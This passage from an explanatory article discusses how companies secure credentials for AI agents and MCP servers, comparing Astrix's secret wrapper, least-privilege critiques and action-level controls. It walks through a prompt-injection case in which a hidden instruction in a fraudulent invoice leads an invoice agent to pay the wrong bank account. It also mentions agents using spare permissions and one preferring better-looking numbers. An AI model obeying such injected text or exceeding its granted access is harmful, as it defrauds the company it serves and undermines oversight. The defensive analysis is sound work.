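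Servers that use OAuth can be insecure too. Zhou and colleagues were able to test 119 of them fully and found at least one flaw in every one, including some that could let an attacker take over a user's account. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) comes closest to the code analysis that Skverer's team left out. It reports an automated check of the code of 10,655 servers, which found servers leaking tokens, API keys and unencrypted login details. This supports Gour's general complaint, but the paper doesn't give a figure for hard-coded keys.

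### The MCP Secret Wrapper

Astrix published a free tool, the MCP Secret Wrapper, alongside the survey. It lets a user keep a GitHub token, for example, in a vault and put only the token's address, rather than the token itself, in the configuration file that starts the GitHub server. According to the instructions reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@astrixsecurity/mcp-secret-wrapper*, the wrapper fetches the token when the server starts and passes it on as an environment variable. The early version listed there worked only with Amazon's vault, with support for three others planned.

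The wrapper keeps the token out of configuration files, so malware that searches a laptop for those files, or a backup that copies them to the cloud, no longer picks it up. Gour described the wrapper as fetching credentials "just in time", which is accurate but could mislead, because in just-in-time access a system grants permission for a task and withdraws it afterwards. The wrapper fetches an existing key, with its permissions unchanged, when the server needs it. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't narrow secrets' permissions or shorten their lifetimes, although a company can set its vault to replace them automatically.

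Intruders who control the laptop may also be able to get the token from the running server's memory or from the vault, which the laptop must have permission to read. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* is more cautious about a similar Amazon tool, calling it "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and telling customers to limit permissions as well.

### Harm within permitted access

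Suppose a company has followed all of Gour's advice, and its invoice agent has a short-lived token that lets it create payments and nothing else. A fraudulent supplier sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it uses the right credential on the right system for a type of action the company approved. The limits on its access keep it out of the customer database but don't prevent the fraudulent payment.

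Other critics think the whole approach suits predictable software rather than agents. A backup job does the same thing every night, so an administrator can work out what access it needs. Davé argues that an agent pursues a goal with no fixed sequence of steps, may need different access on each attempt, and will use any spare permissions that help. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, also contrasts agents with static service accounts. The usual methods are "insufficient in precisely the places where risk accumulates", according to a segment published by SC Media. These critics have interests of their own. Aembit, an identity-security company, first published Davé's article on its site, and aizome, a start-up that sells identity security for agents, sponsored the SC Media segment.

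Their objection weakens Gour's argument less than it seems to, because a firm limit on an agent's access becomes more valuable if nobody can predict what the agent will do. Davé himself recommends narrowly scoped credentials. But unpredictability does undermine least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task requires, because an administrator who can't foresee the agent's steps has to guess what access it needs. If the administrator grants too little, the agent fails at legitimate work, and after a few complaints the administrator is likely to grant more.

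Gour's reply, which he was already giving in 2024, is to watch how agents behave. This should catch an invoice agent that suddenly starts reading personnel files. It is less promising for an agent whose work varies from day to day, because almost anything might look unusual and a single payment to the wrong account might look normal. The action rules of March 2026 are a second reply, and they can stop an agent before it acts. But the rules Granot describes depend on the user, the platform and the system involved, so they wouldn't distinguish an honest payment from a fraudulent one by the same agent.

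Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes how a company might go further than Astrix's published rules. It keeps Gour's starting point, short-lived credentials, but also evaluates each action against the agent's assigned task and what the agent has already accessed. An agent's permissions can only shrink as it works, so one that had read confidential records could lose the ability to send messages outside the company.

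There is good independent evidence that companies and developers handle agents' credentials badly. There is much less evidence that Astrix's remedies work, and it comes mostly from the company's own demonstrations and customer stories. No outside test of its behaviour monitoring or action rules seems to be public. A useful test would measure how many harmful actions these controls stopped and how much legitimate work they blocked.

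Astrix can point to some outside approval. *Beyond the Prompt*, published on Astrix's site, describes a Gartner report arguing that the industry should focus on agents' actions instead of filtering their prompts (Mogilevsky, 2026). In April 2026 the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used security checklists, released three guides to securing AI, including one for MCP that covers access to tools, the management of non-human identities and record-keeping. But Astrix co-wrote the guides with the Center and Cequence, another security company (CIS, 2026). The guides show that a respected body was willing to put its name to the approach, but they don't test whether Astrix's products deliver it.

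Gour doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about the risks of AI beyond company security. The posts on his Astrix Security author page cover cloud apps, service accounts, the CircleCI breach and Astrix's own business. His discussion of the agent that prefers better-looking numbers comes closest to the larger debate about AI systems acting against their owners' wishes, and he treats it as a matter of permissions and audits.
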